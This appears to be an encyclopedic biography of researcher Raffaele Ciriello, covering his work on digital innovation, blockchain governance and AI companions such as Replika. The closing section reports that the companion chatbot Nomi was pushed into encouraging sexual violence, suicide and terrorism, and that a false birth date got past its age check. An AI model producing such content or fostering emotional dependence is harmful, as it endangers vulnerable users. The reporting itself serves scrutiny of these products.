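# Raffaele Ciriello: career and research, from digital innovation to AI companions

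## Education and academic posts

Raffaele F. Ciriello is an information systems scholar and a senior lecturer at the University of Sydney's business school. He trained in Germany and Switzerland. He first studied how software firms develop new ideas and later turned to blockchains, which are shared transaction records that many computers keep so that no single party controls them. Outside his field, he is known mainly for his work on AI companions, chatbots such as Replika that act as a friend, partner or confidant.

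The news report *Users of AI chatbot companions*, carried by the Australian Psychological Society, calls Ciriello an "information systems specialist". Weijers and Munn call him an "AI scholar" in *AI companions can relieve loneliness*, where they repeat his warning about the false empathy of AI friends. The first description fits his training better, since his degrees are in information systems. His published profiles mention no training in psychology or medicine, so his authority on companion chatbots comes from studying technology in use rather than from clinical work. He speaks about them often. According to his Australian Institute of International Affairs profile, *Dr Raffaele F. Ciriello*, he has made more than 100 media commentaries, in outlets including *The Economist* and the *Financial Times*.

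### The field of information systems

Information systems (IS), an academic field based mostly in business schools, is the study of how people and organisations design, use and govern digital technology. The closest field to it is computer science. Computer scientists typically want to know whether an algorithm gives the right answer, how much computing it needs, or whether an attacker can break it. IS scholars are more interested in what happens when people use the program at work or at home, such as who adopts it, who works around it, how it changes a job, and who sets its rules. The two fields overlap, and many IS researchers also build software.

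The language model that produces a companion chatbot's replies is a subject for computer science. IS researchers can study the app's price and business model, and the attachments users form to it, which the company can alter with a software update. Such questions are common in IS, though researchers have asked them more often about accounting software than about companion apps.

Ciriello's discipline at the University of Sydney Business School places its work "at the intersection of people, work practices and organizations" in a job advertisement titled *Senior Lecturer or Associate Professor Position*. It also says it has a tradition of qualitative research from social constructivist and critical perspectives. Social constructivists hold that what a technology is depends partly on the meaning people give it, while critical researchers ask who gains or loses power because of it.

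Qualitative researchers use interviews, observation and documents to explain how something comes about in a particular setting, rather than to measure how common it is. For *From Process to Practice* (2017), part of Ciriello's doctoral-era work, Ciriello, Richter and Schwabe followed innovation at two Swiss software companies for nearly three years. Such a study can reveal habits that a survey designer would not have known to ask about, but two firms are too few to show how widespread those habits are. The same limit applies to much of what Ciriello has published since.

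### Dialectical inquiry

Ciriello has promoted dialectical inquiry more than any other method. It is a form of qualitative research that explains a phenomenon through the opposing forces within it. The idea comes from philosophy, above all Hegel and Marx. The researcher looks for two forces that oppose but depend on each other, follows their conflict over time, and explains change as its outcome.

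*Digital Innovation* (2018), a short overview article by Ciriello, Richter and Schwabe, gives a standard business example using the organisation theorist James March's terms. An IT department has to keep current systems stable and gradually improve them, which March called exploitation. It also has to try out technologies that the business might depend on in ten years, which he called exploration. Both compete for the same people and money, and the caution that keeps services reliable hinders experimentation. Yet exploitation funds exploration, and a firm that never explores will eventually have nothing left to exploit. Common management advice, which the article attributes to the consultancy Gartner, is to run the IT department in two separate modes. A dialectical researcher would ask how the separation affects each side.

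Ciriello learned to argue for dialectical inquiry alongside Lars Mathiassen, a professor at Georgia State University who has long used the method. In August 2021 they presented it at the University of Sydney's seminar *Dialectics in Information Systems Research* (2021), recommending it for "the conflicts, dilemmas, and paradoxes in everyday life". They also said it could help information systems scholars get into good journals. Later that year they offered a workshop, *Dialectical Inquiry in Information Systems Research* (Ciriello and Mathiassen, 2021), at the International Conference on Information Systems, the field's main annual meeting, with two 90-minute sessions for colleagues with no prior knowledge of the subject.

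A full paper followed at the next year's conference. In *Dialectical Inquiry in Information Systems Research*, Ciriello and Mathiassen (2022) reviewed 63 dialectical studies from 18 journals over three decades and drew six principles from them. They did so because good IS journals had begun to welcome dialectical work, but researchers had little guidance on how to do it and reviewers had little on how to judge it. The guidance for reviewers matters more, since anyone who looks for opposites will probably find some, and readers need a way to tell a tension that drives events from one that the researcher has imposed on them. The count of 63 is generous because it includes studies that use dialectics only implicitly, whose authors may never have used the word.

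At the same conference in December 2025, Hietala, Ciriello and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to AI governance in *From Dialectics to Multilectics*, which describes networks of tensions instead of single pairs.

### Stuttgart and Zurich, 2008–2017

Ciriello entered the field through its German-language branch, *Wirtschaftsinformatik*, which combines business administration and computer science. According to the CV on his former University of Zurich staff page, *Dr. Raffaele Fabio Ciriello*, he studied for his bachelor's degree at the universities of Hohenheim, Stuttgart and Bologna from 2008 to 2012. Later profiles list only Stuttgart, as the university that awarded the degree. He also worked part-time for one of the information systems chairs at Hohenheim.

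His bachelor's thesis, *NegoWS*, was about a negotiation support web service. Negotiation support software helps the parties exchange offers, track open issues and compare each offer with their priorities. A web service makes these functions available to other programs over the internet. The thesis won the Alma Mater Stuttgart Award for outstanding bachelor theses.

In 2012 he moved to the University of Zurich for a master's degree in information systems, on a fast track for future doctoral students. During the same two years he worked as a software engineer at Avaloq, a Swiss supplier of banking software, with hours ranging from 40 per cent to full time. He graduated *summa cum laude* in 2014 with a thesis on innovation practices in the software industry. By then his interest had moved from a piece of software to the people who come up with ideas for software.

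He joined the University of Zurich's Information Management Research Group as a full-time doctoral student and research assistant in May 2014. His staff page gave his subject as "emergent human practices in the context of digital innovation", or roughly, the working habits people develop while creating new digital products, whether or not official procedures provide for them. In a project in this area, *Software Innovation Practices*, researchers at the university studied how one person's idea becomes something colleagues can see and discuss, and how it then spreads through an IT company. Ciriello also taught a master's course in information management each autumn from 2014 to 2016 and a seminar on the same subject each spring from 2015 to 2017.

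He completed the doctorate in 2017, and his author profile at Independent Australia, a news and opinion site, confirms the year. Ciriello and colleagues give the dissertation's title as *Digital Innovation: People, Practices, Tools*. His entry in an online computer science bibliography, *Raffaele Ciriello*, lists seven conference papers through 2017, the earliest from 2013, before he formally began the doctorate.

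### Copenhagen and Sydney

His next post was at the IT University of Copenhagen, a small Danish university devoted to digital technology. He was an assistant professor there, according to the biography for his 2021 seminar at the University of Sydney. The 2018 overview article lists him as "Prof. Dr.", but it gives his two co-authors the same title, so the title doesn't indicate his rank.

The date of his move to Copenhagen is less certain, as neither his Zurich page nor his Sydney biographies give one. He was still scheduled to teach in Zurich in the spring of 2017, and the journal accepted the overview article, with his Copenhagen address on it, in August 2018, so he must have moved between those dates. The Copenhagen repository also holds his 2017 paper on the two Swiss firms, which might suggest he moved early in that period, but one of his co-authors also worked in Copenhagen and could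 equally be the reason it is there. The university gave him its Award for Teaching Excellence in 2018.

Ciriello has worked at the University of Sydney since 2020, according to his speaker biography in the university's *Learning and Teaching Forum*. He started as a lecturer, which in Australia is a regular academic rank and not a teaching-only job. His 2021 biography gives the rank as "Assistant Professor", so he stayed at the same grade when he changed countries. In Zurich he had belonged to a department of informatics, but in Sydney he joined a business school. The university's *Academic staff* page lists about thirty people in his discipline.

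Ciriello was later promoted to senior lecturer, but no dated source gives the year. The forum biography still lists him as a lecturer. That page dates from 2023 or later, because it refers to a report from that year, but its wording is identical to that of an earlier University of Sydney forum page, so the organisers may have reused an old text. In Australia, a senior lecturer ranks one step below an associate professor. The Sydney discipline's advertisement, which covers both ranks, suggests that the school expects a senior lecturer to have an established record in the field's premier journals, experience leading externally funded projects, and proof of good teaching.

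Up to 2018, Ciriello's bibliography contains only conference papers. From 2019 it also includes journal articles, two of them in the *European Journal of Information Systems*, one of the field's leading journals. By 2024 he had published at least 35 papers. His subjects changed as he moved between posts. Blockchain first appears in a title in 2019, in a paper on music platforms from his Copenhagen years. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, from whom he takes his idea of compassion, first appears in a title in 2024.

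### Standing in the field

Most of Ciriello's honours are for service to other scholars. In his Sydney biography he lists three awards as an outstanding associate editor, two from the International Conference on Information Systems (2019 and 2021) and one from the European Conference on Information Systems (2022). Associate editors are unpaid. They find reviewers for a batch of submissions, weigh the reviewers' reports and recommend which papers to accept.

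According to the same biography, the Association for Information Systems, the field's international scholarly society, made him a Distinguished Member in 2021. Under the rules in the association's *AIS Distinguished Member List*, a candidate needs five years of unbroken membership, service in a significant role, and at least one publication in a journal of the association or an affiliate. A higher grade, *cum laude*, requires ten years, a leadership role and four publications. The title therefore recognises commitment to the association more than research achievement. If the same rules held in 2021, Ciriello had been a member since 2016 at the latest, when he was still a doctoral student.

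His editorial post probably gives him more influence. *Communications of the Association for Information Systems* (CAIS), which publishes tutorials, commentaries and debates as well as research papers, has appointed him editor of its Debate department. The announcement introduced him as a tenured senior lecturer, so the appointment came after his promotion. The department dates from 2014. Its first editor, Kautz (2014), explained in *Inaugural Debate Section* that the editor initiates debates but relies on the community for suggestions and material. The editor therefore has some say over which disagreements the field debates in the journal, and the job suits someone whose preferred method starts from opposition.

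Ciriello had already co-written a paper for the journal, *Six Inversion Strategies for Avoiding Rejection in Academic Publishing* (Ciriello and Thatcher, 2023). He and Thatcher reversed the usual advice to young researchers by listing what gets papers rejected. They warned against mixing methods indiscriminately, claiming too much and flattering people. Once the reviews are in, they warned against picking fights or continuing with a paper that has no future.

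Ciriello has also mentored more than 45 graduate students, according to his Independent Australia profile. The profile gives no breakdown, and "mentored" could include informal advice as well as supervision of master's theses and doctoral projects.

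## Research on digital innovation and blockchain

Ciriello researched software firms mostly with Alexander Richter, a colleague in both Zurich and Copenhagen, and Gerhard Schwabe of the University of Zurich. He studied blockchain with a wider group of co-authors, asking how people govern a system that has no central owner.

### What makes an innovation digital

In their 2018 overview article, Ciriello and colleagues define digital innovation as innovating products, processes or business models using digital technology platforms as a means or an end, within one organisation or across several. The article is mainly conceptual, and much of its account of digital technology comes from earlier work by the information systems scholar Youngjin Yoo and his co-authors.

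Digital technology differs from other materials in ways that change how people innovate with it. Any digital device can store, alter and send digitised information on any subject. Programmers can also change a product after customers have bought it. Tesla, for example, updates its cars over the air and diagnoses faults remotely, which changes what customers need from a garage. Because people use digital technology to make more of it, newcomers can start cheaply and grow fast.

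The iPhone illustrates two results. It combined a music player, camera, satellite navigation unit, browser and telephone, which the article calls convergence. Through the App Store, outside developers could then keep adding functions that Apple had not planned, which the article calls generativity. A product that others can build on in this way is a platform, and its owner's rules strongly affect what they build. Apple's and Google's app stores are technically similar, but developers innovate differently on each because the companies design and govern them differently.

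The definition covers almost any new product with software in it. It is more useful for explaining why such products keep changing after launch than for distinguishing digital innovations from other innovations.

### From process to practice

Textbooks usually describe innovation as a series of stages. In one version cited in the overview article, a firm generates ideas, screens them, experiments, commercialises the best and then spreads them. Ciriello and his co-authors accept that managers need such schemes to coordinate work, but argue that the stages a firm says it follows show too little about how its employees innovate.

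In their 2017 conference paper on the two Swiss firms, Ciriello and colleagues therefore looked at what people do with digital artefacts such as slide decks, prototypes and software tools. They identified four practices: making sense of an idea, aligning mental models (getting several people to picture the same product), negotiating solution paths and crafting the idea. These practices are interrelated and don't follow one another like the stages in a process chart.

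The overview article gives an example from one of the firms, a banking software company it calls BITS. The founders had driven innovation in the early years and now wanted ideas from employees, so the company held exhibitions of early concepts and introduced a phased process. Employees were already using prototypes and slides to develop ideas, gather supporters and persuade managers, often informally. Once the company understood this, it could offer tools that helped informal projects move into official development, and it avoided management measures that would have unintentionally stopped them. The article gives no figures on whether more ideas reached customers as a result.

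### Prototypes that persuade and mislead

*When Prototyping Meets Storytelling* (2017), by Ciriello, Richter and Schwabe, gives the fullest published account of the fieldwork. It is a case study of how people use software prototypes to communicate new ideas. BITS had around 1,400 employees, and the other firm, CustomSoft, which built software to order, had about 350. Between February 2013 and December 2015, Ciriello spent 211 full days at the two companies and conducted 95 interviews, averaging an hour each. The team also analysed 17 prototypes. People at BITS treated him as an insider, while at CustomSoft he remained an outside observer.

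Earlier researchers had seen stories mainly as a way for developers and users to understand each other. Ciriello and his co-authors concluded that innovators also use stories to win over decision makers, and that a prototype persuades few people without a story about who would use it and why. They sorted what they observed into practices and malpractices.

| Decision | What helped | What did harm |
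|---|---|---|
| Which story to tell | Contrasting today's situation with a better one and asking for action | Telling a "fairy tale" that did not fit the listener's work |
| How much detail to give | Showing only what the idea needs | Over-engineering parts that did not matter |
| How to involve the audience | Developing the story together, version by version | Building alone and imposing the result, or settling too early on what to build |
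| How to spread the idea | Passing on the prototype together with its story | Trying to please every stakeholder equally |

One BITS team used a photo story to show senior bank managers how customers could make payments or buy property on a mobile device. Several banks joined a partnership, the team later sent the banks' chief executives iPads for Christmas with the prototype installed, and the product went ahead. But when the team showed a private bank how a customer might finance a house, the bank's advisers objected that their wealthy clients do not usually borrow to buy one. In another case, an employee made a clickable mock-up with no working code behind it. The executive board wanted it online within a week, and staff had to work nights.

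Many of these accounts come from people looking back on projects whose outcome they already knew, so the labels partly reflect how the projects turned out. BITS developers sometimes slipped a feature into a release without asking the customer. The study calls this a "submarine attack" and lists it as a malpractice, although one interviewee said it sometimes works well. The study shows in detail how a prototype can sway a decision, but not whether firms with better stories bring more products to market.

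### PowerPoint as help and hindrance

In *The paradoxical effects of digital artefacts on innovation practices* (2019), Ciriello, Richter and Schwabe analysed how people at a software firm used a single digital artefact, PowerPoint, over several years. They found three paradoxes, or pairs of opposed but interdependent effects: freedom and captivity, clarity and ambiguity, and scarcity and abundance.

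The prototyping study shows how a PowerPoint deck can both clarify a prototype and leave it ambiguous. One interviewee put screenshots of a prototype into PowerPoint, described the function shown in each and emailed the file, which saved explaining it in person. Colleagues could open the deck without special software and pass it on. But screenshots aren't interactive, and without the deck's author there to explain, a sales manager and a programmer may interpret the same bullet point differently. Whoever presents the deck next also adds their own commentary. One team had seen its message weaken as people retold it, so it made short films of its prototypes that colleagues could show without adding any explanation.

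The deck spreads because it is short and simple, which also makes it ambiguous. If it had more detail, busy managers might stop reading. A film is clearer, but it takes more work to make and colleagues can't easily change it.

The 2017 paper treated good and bad uses of a prototype as separate habits, so a firm could teach people the good ones. The 2019 article instead recommends ways of coping with the problem, because training cannot remove it if the same use of PowerPoint has both good and bad effects. Ciriello and his co-authors also extended the argument to modelling tools, the programs developers use to draw diagrams of a system.

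### Blockchain and tokenised index funds

Ciriello soon applied the idea of paradox to blockchain in *The Paradoxical Effects of Blockchain Technology on Social Networking Practices* (2018), a conference paper written with Beck and Thatcher. His online bibliography, *Raffaele Ciriello*, lists no title for it, so his blockchain research appears to start a year later than it did.

The computers that hold copies of a blockchain, called nodes, collect new entries in a block and add it only if enough of them agree that it follows the rules. Each block contains the previous block's hash, an identifier calculated from that block's contents. Changing an old entry therefore breaks the link to the next block, and the other nodes reject the altered copy. Anyone can read, submit and check entries in an open blockchain such as Bitcoin, while only approved parties can check them in a permissioned one.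 Many blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met.

*Tokenized index funds* (2021) applies this technology to investing. An index fund holds a basket of assets in proportions set by a published rule, so nobody has to predict which assets will do best. Tokenising the fund means issuing its shares as tokens, which are entries on a blockchain that their owners can trade.

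Suppose such a fund must hold 50 per cent asset A, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C. It has $1 million and has issued 10,000 tokens, each worth $100. If A rises by 10 per cent and the others don't move, the fund is worth $1.05 million and each token $105. A now makes up more than half of the fund, so a smart contract sells $25,000 of it and buys $15,000 of B and $10,000 of C. No fund manager has to approve the trades, but someone still has to choose the rule, and the program needs a trustworthy source for the price of A.

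The paper's subtitle describes it as a concept and a research framework. Such a proposal can explain how a fund might work and which questions lawyers, economists and programmers would have to answer, but it cannot show that investors would be better off. Tokenised funds have since come into use. *The Emergence of Tokenized Investment Funds and Their Use Cases* (Azar, Carapella and colleagues, 2025) describes two, BUIDL and FOBXX, whose shares investors can exchange instantly for a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a fixed value. Both hold cash-like assets and short-term government debt, so they support the idea of tokenising a fund more than that of tokenising an index.

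### Music rights and collective action

The music industry was a harder test for Ciriello, because its assets already had powerful owners. In *Tuning into Blockchain*, Torbensen and Ciriello (2019) asked how the industry could create value with blockchain. Alexandra Torbensen, the lead author, was at the IT University of Copenhagen. The case study draws on ten interviews from the spring of 2018, mostly at collecting societies, rights platforms and blockchain start-ups. The seven organisations listed in the sample include two individuals, a musician and a music manager.

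A song carries separate rights in the composition and in the recording, which usually belong to a publisher and a record label. To pay royalties, someone has to match each stream to the people behind both. When labels sold CDs, they had to complete the information about these people before releasing an album. Now anyone can upload a song within minutes and leave most of that information blank. Organisations keep their own databases, often typed in by hand, which together contain more than 70 spellings of Tchaikovsky's name. One interviewee reported that 42 per cent of the tracks in a large set of streaming data had no composer or author listed.

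A shared blockchain could hold one version of the data, and smart contracts could pay the royalties. The interviews suggested that the main obstacle was a conflict of interests. Labels and publishers have the catalogues and the money, but a public record could expose the terms of their deals, and the current system lets them keep royalties that nobody can match to an owner. Artists and composers would gain from the change but lack the power to make it. Some also don't want the extra work, like the musician in the study, who was happy to leave the paperwork to his label.

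One interviewee asked, "Who should control this system?" Torbensen and Ciriello did not claim to know. They thought an open platform might shift power to artists, or established companies might build a private blockchain to run their existing business more efficiently. Their ten interviews uncovered this conflict but were too few to predict its outcome.

The authors also found that many professionals hesitated to go first without knowing whether others would follow. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all took part but each has a reason to wait. Ciriello studied another such problem in *Digital contact-tracing adoption in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), an article about apps that warn people who have been near an infected person.

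Such an app can record an encounter only if both people use it. If 20 per cent of a population has the app and people mix at random, it covers 4 per cent of encounters. At 60 per cent, it covers 36 per cent. Tripling the number of users therefore multiplies its coverage by nine, but the first users get very little in return for their battery power and personal data. The article's subtitle describes the issue as "IT governance for collective action at the societal level". On that view, besides a good app, people need to know who holds the data, what the government may do with it and when collection will stop.

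### A design that keeps the labels in charge

Ciriello and Torbensen returned to music in *Blockchain-based digital rights management systems* (2023), written with Magnus Rotvit Perlt Hansen and Christoph Müller-Bloch. They proposed a design for a system meant to get royalties to the right people, rather than to restrict copying, the usual purpose of digital rights management software. They cited research in which record sales rose by 10 per cent after the four biggest labels removed such restrictions.

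Under the design, everyone could read the record of who owns which rights, and rights owners could propose entries, but only labels and publishers could approve them. A smart contract would then calculate the royalties for each use of a song and pay them in a stablecoin, preferably one tied to a steady currency such as the US dollar or the Swiss franc. Musicians would no longer have to trust a label to calculate royalties correctly, but they would still have to trust it to approve the data used in the calculation.

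The authors chose this arrangement partly because a rights database is of little use without the labels' existing catalogues. They say openly that it would let labels and publishers keep their status and influence, and one expert who reviewed the proposal called it a "centralized blockchain system". The arrangement is a compromise with the companies whose lack of interest had been the main obstacle in the 2019 study. It may not offer them enough, because the licensing structures would still be public and the labels would give up royalties that they can now legally withhold. The authors assume that a more efficient system would benefit everyone, but none of the organisations they interviewed was a major label or publisher.

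Ten experts read the proposal for the system, which had not been built, and filled in a questionnaire. Three of them also gave interviews. The experts agreed that the proposal addressed an important problem in an accessible way, but they differed more on whether it was new, workable and effective. Those with technical knowledge were more confident than those with business experience. One warned that anti-money-laundering law would prevent most European musicians from receiving the payments. The panel was also friendly, since four members had taken part in the earlier interviews and three had approached the researchers with comments on a previous version. An evaluation like this can expose flaws before anyone spends money on a system, but it would take a trial with real catalogues to find out whether the industry would adopt it.

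### Why company blockchains centralise

By 2024, Ciriello was studying blockchains that companies had already set up. Many of these are highly centralised, although people widely expect blockchain to spread control. *Formative Archetypes in Enterprise Blockchain Governance* (Viguerie, Ciriello and Zavolokina, 2024) examines this mismatch by comparing four company blockchains on how far some participants dominated the project in its early days and how open it was to others.

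They gave each case its own type. Walmart's freight system, DL Freight, was a "chief", and Contour, a network for trade finance, was a "clan". MediLedger, which the company Chronicled set up for the medicines trade, was a "custodian", and the Swiss car-data project Cardossier was a "consortium". They argue that the way a blockchain starts shapes how it develops, so one with dominant participants and limited openness later becomes more centralised. Because each type has only one case, readers cannot tell which features belong to the type and which to the company. Still, the argument is relevant to the music proposal, which would have the industry's most powerful companies approve data from the start.

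Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are usually more open, but they also need someone to maintain the software and settle disputes over the rules. Ciriello wrote the conceptual paper *Sustaining the Crypto Commons* (2024) with Vitali Mindel and Lars Mathiassen, his partner in promoting dialectical inquiry. The three treat cryptocurrencies as a commons, a resource that many people share and have to look after together, like a fishing ground. They propose studying a cryptocurrency's infrastructures and superstructures together, at both the micro and the macro level. In ordinary usage, infrastructure would cover the computers and code, and superstructure the institutions and beliefs that grow up around them. The framework can help researchers notice connections they have missed, such as how a technical change affects the community that has to accept it, but it cannot show which form of governance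 keeps a cryptocurrency going.

When Ciriello turned to AI companions, he again looked for opposing effects of one technology, this time on people's emotional lives. The question of control became simpler and more serious because users of a companion app depend on one company, which can change the chatbot without asking them, whereas Bitcoin users who dislike a rule change can keep running the old software.

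## How he came to study AI companions

An AI companion keeps a steady personality, remembers what its user has told it and responds with apparent warmth for months or years, whereas assistants such as Siri carry out tasks. In *Understanding Human Companionship with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of information systems research on Replika, Ekandjo (2026) classes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool rather than a companion. But many people use ChatGPT for company, which makes it hard to decide which products a law on companions should cover.

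Replika launched in 2017. Its users create a digital partner to talk to, and those who pay for the Pro version can make the relationship romantic. It had more than 10 million users by the time Ciriello published his first study of it.

### Replika's update in 2023

In early 2023, after Italian regulators raised concerns about children seeing inappropriate content, Replika's maker, Luka, turned off the chatbots' erotic role-play. Users described their grief on Reddit, and one wrote that the change "hurt like hell", according to The Monitor Magazine's *Replika*. A leather-shop owner in Denver, who thought of his chatbot as his wife, called her a shell of her former self. He was overjoyed when Luka restored the role-play in March, UnHerd (2023) reported.

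Ciriello documented the protest, which users remember as "the lobotomy". In ABC News' *APS discusses AI chatbot companions with ABC*, he compared their reaction to how people react when they lose a human partner, and said he had never seen anything like it. Some users had talked of suicide.

He doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he took up the subject, so any reason has to be inferred from his papers. He already explained technology through opposing forces, and Replika suited that approach because the conflict was visible and users had written down what they felt. It also raised the question of control, which he knew from his work on blockchain.

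He worked on it with Oliver Hannon, Angelina Ying Chen and Emmanuelle Vaast. Hannon and Chen were at the University of Sydney, where Chen was a PhD student in the business school, and Vaast was an information systems professor at McGill University in Montreal. Zara Rubinsztein joined them for the 2025 follow-up. Rubinsztein and Ciriello had already written a conference paper on digisexuality (sexuality that depends on digital technology).

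### Three tensions

Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues presented the Replika study, *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, at a conference in Hawaii in January 2024. They used documents and social media posts to identify three tensions.

The companionship-alienation irony is that a chatbot can relieve its user's loneliness but also separate them from other people. ABC News interviewed a retired American professor who joined Replika 13 months after her wife died and now talks to her chatbot for about two hours a day. She said it had shown her more empathy about her arthritis than she had ever received. She had also met more people through her blog about the relationship. Ciriello said in the same report that other users keep their companions secret because of stigma and shame.

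The autonomy-control paradox is that users want the freedom to shape their own relationships, while the provider is responsible for what its product does. The 2023 update is an example. Without it, children might have gone on seeing sexual content, but in making it Luka overruled adult users and changed chatbots that some of them loved as partners.

The utility-ethicality dilemma is the conflict between running a profitable service and upholding principles such as privacy, justice and well-being. Luka, the company behind Replika, charges users extra for romance, which gives it a reason to encourage attachment. It has advertised "the AI companion who cares" while stating elsewhere that the chatbot isn't sentient. A more sober advertisement would be more honest but would probably sell fewer subscriptions. Italy's data watchdog fined the company $5.6 million in 2025.

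Posts written during a protest are good evidence of what people were fighting about, but much weaker evidence about Replika's users as a whole, since satisfied users had little reason to write.

### What users told the researchers

In the follow-up, *A.I., All Too Human A.I* (2025), Ciriello, Chen and colleagues analysed 18 interviews, 93 surveys and 166 social media posts. They report that 50 per cent of users saw the AI as a friend, 31 per cent as a sexual partner and 19 per cent as a counsellor, although the users knew it wasn't human.

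These percentages describe the people who answered the team's questions, not companion users in general. ABC News reported the same split for 122 respondents while the study was under review. The percentages are unlikely to come from the 93 surveys alone, because no whole number of people out of 93 rounds to 50 per cent. ABC News also described the middle group as using AI for "sex or romance", which is broader than seeing it as a sexual partner.

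The authors found that users swing between connection and alienation and suppress their awareness that the AI is artificial. Drawing on Nietzsche, they interpret this as a craving for emulated empathy that reflects the human struggle for meaning in a meaningless world. Interviews can reveal these swings but can't establish that a search for meaning causes them. Because the participants were volunteers and there was no comparison group, the study also can't establish how common alienation is, or whether it began before people used the chatbot. In the initial results, 69 per cent said the AI had affected their real-world relationships, but some wanted more human contact as a result and others wanted less.

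One possible reason for the difference is attachment style, a person's habitual way of handling closeness. In *Exploring Attachment and Trust in AI Companion Use* (2024), lead author Phoebe Sharpe and Ciriello planned to survey experienced users about it. They expected attachment style to affect how people use companions, and trust in other people to alter that effect. The study was still in progress, so the paper reported no results.

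In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) reported results on attachment from a survey of 277 active users. They compared securely attached people, who are comfortable with closeness, with three insecure groups. Avoidant people keep their distance, anxious people seek constant reassurance, and ambivalent people swing between the two. Among insecure users as a whole, lonelier people felt more intimacy with their companion, and this link was clearest in the avoidant and ambivalent groups. Older users also reported more intimacy than younger ones.

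The paper also reports that loneliness goes with less intimacy among secure users, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.364 to 0.026, so the data are compatible with no link. The difference between secure and insecure users is better supported. The avoidant group had only about 28 people, and the model explained 12.5 per cent of the variation in intimacy.

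The team recruited mainly in Replika's online communities, with Luka's permission and support, and 56 per cent of respondents used their companion several times a day. The sample therefore includes few casual users or people who had stopped using their companion. This time respondents could choose more than one role for the AI. Thirty-five per cent called it a friend, 26 per cent a romantic partner, 23 per cent a sexual partner, 15 per cent a counsellor or mentor and 12 per cent a colleague. Some rejected these labels and called it a toy.

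The subtitle of Ciriello's *Artificial companionship* (2025) mentions the hedgehog's dilemma, Schopenhauer's parable about the problem of closeness, in which animals huddle together for warmth but prick one another with their quills. An AI companion seems to offer closeness without the risk of being hurt, which may be why it appeals to avoidant people. According to the 2026 paper, this safety is partly an illusion, since the provider can change the companion's behaviour at any time.

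### The dehumanAIsation hypothesis

The dehumanAIsation hypothesis is that the more people humanise AI, the more they risk dehumanising themselves. The idea came from *Feels Like Empathy*, a 2023 critical literature review in which Chen, Koegel and colleagues called it a "(de)humanisation paradox". Ciriello and Chen presented the hypothesis to general readers in October 2024 in *Humanising AI could lead us to dehumanise ourselves*.

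Ciriello and Chen begin their argument with anthropomorphism, the old habit of attributing human traits to nonhuman things. Chatbots encourage this habit because they appear to think and feel. Ciriello and Chen take this appearance to be false, since humans feel emotions and AI only simulates them. But companies still have a financial incentive to get users attached to products that seem to care.

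Ciriello and Chen also argue that people who rely on AI for emotional support could become less tolerant of the imperfections of real relationships, and that their social skills could weaken. They call this "emotional deskilling". Some users may then replace human relationships with artificial ones, which Ciriello and Chen expect to increase loneliness and alienation, the problems companions are supposed to relieve.

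The authors acknowledge that their premise that AI feels nothing touches on the hard problem of consciousness. Their prediction doesn't depend on that premise, because a user could lose patience with friends whether or not the chatbot has feelings. The premise matters more to their complaint that companies deceive customers. The prediction rests on deskilling and replacement, which the authors present as possibilities but don't measure. "Dehumanising" also covers two different losses. People might value empathy less because a program can imitate it, or they might become worse at it, and either could happen without the other.

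Ciriello and Chen wanted governments to outlaw exaggerated claims of "genuine empathy", fine companies that make them and shut down repeat offenders. They also asked for clear privacy policies without hidden terms. A ban on exaggerated claims would help people who believe the advertising, but it would do less for those in the 2025 follow-up, who became attached to the AI even though they knew it wasn't human.

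### Do companions make people lonelier?

Experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, suggest the opposite, at least in the short term. According to Ciriello, Gal and Turel, they show that a week with a companion can relieve loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. This is strong evidence against the idea that companions make people lonelier from the start, but it doesn't settle the dehumanAIsation hypothesis, because a week is too short for someone to lose social skills or let friendships lapse.

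A Stanford study led by Yutong Zhang and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 fits the hypothesis better. According to *Social Junk Food* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the study, the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being, and the link was strongest among those with the fewest people to confide in. Zhang called AI companionship a social snack, if not junk food.

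According to the blog, confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction", but a link between disclosure and low well-being can't show that. Unhappy people may confide in chatbots more, especially if they have nobody else to talk to. Well-being is also broader than loneliness, so the study tests a related claim rather than the one Ciriello and Chen make.

Users' reports are mixed. The chief executive of Chai, a rival companion app, pointed ABC News to an earlier Stanford study of 1,006 students who used Replika. It found more social engagement overall, and 30 students said the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nan Gao at the University of New South Wales led a study of more than 200 participants, of whom 95 per cent were satisfied with their AI companions but 63 per cent had become less interested in real-life relationships. People can evidently enjoy a companion and still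 withdraw from others, so satisfaction is a poor measure of the harm that concerns Ciriello and Chen.

A better test would follow similar people with and without AI companions for many months and record both their loneliness and their contact with other people. Linthicum (2026) acknowledges in *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop co-organised with the AI company Anthropic, that research has trouble keeping up with the products. So far, there is stronger evidence for short-term relief than for long-term harm.

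### The Nomi test

Early in 2025, a member of the public emailed Ciriello extensive documentation of harmful content from Nomi, a companion made by the start-up Glimpse AI. He tested the chatbot himself and published the results that April. *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (Ciriello, 2025) reports that in under 90 minutes the free version produced material encouraging sexual violence, child abuse, suicide, terrorism and racial hatred. A false birth date and a throwaway email address were enough to get past the age check.

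He asked lawmakers to consider banning companions that foster emotional bonds without essential safeguards, such as detecting a mental health crisis and directing the user to professional help. He argued that regulators should impose large fines on providers whose chatbots incite illegal acts, and shut down repeat offenders. He also urged parents and teachers to talk to young people about companions, watch for secrecy and set clear limits.

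The company replied that anyone can "jailbreak" a major language model, meaning trick it into breaking its rules, and accused Ciriello of doing this in bad faith. It said Nomi was for adults only and that several users credited the app with saving their lives. It also complained that he refused to supply evidence. *The Conversation*, which published his article, had sent the company a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript, citing his confidentiality and legal liability.

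The test showed that Nomi's safeguards could fail, and the company didn't deny that they had. But without the transcript, outsiders can't judge how hard he had to push, and a single test by someone looking for failures can't show how often ordinary users meet such content. The company's jailbreak defence is hard to reconcile with its promotion of Nomi as "unfiltered and uncensored". Its claim that Nomi was only for adults was also doubtful, since Google's app store rated the app as suitable from age 12.

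### From fines to a duty of care

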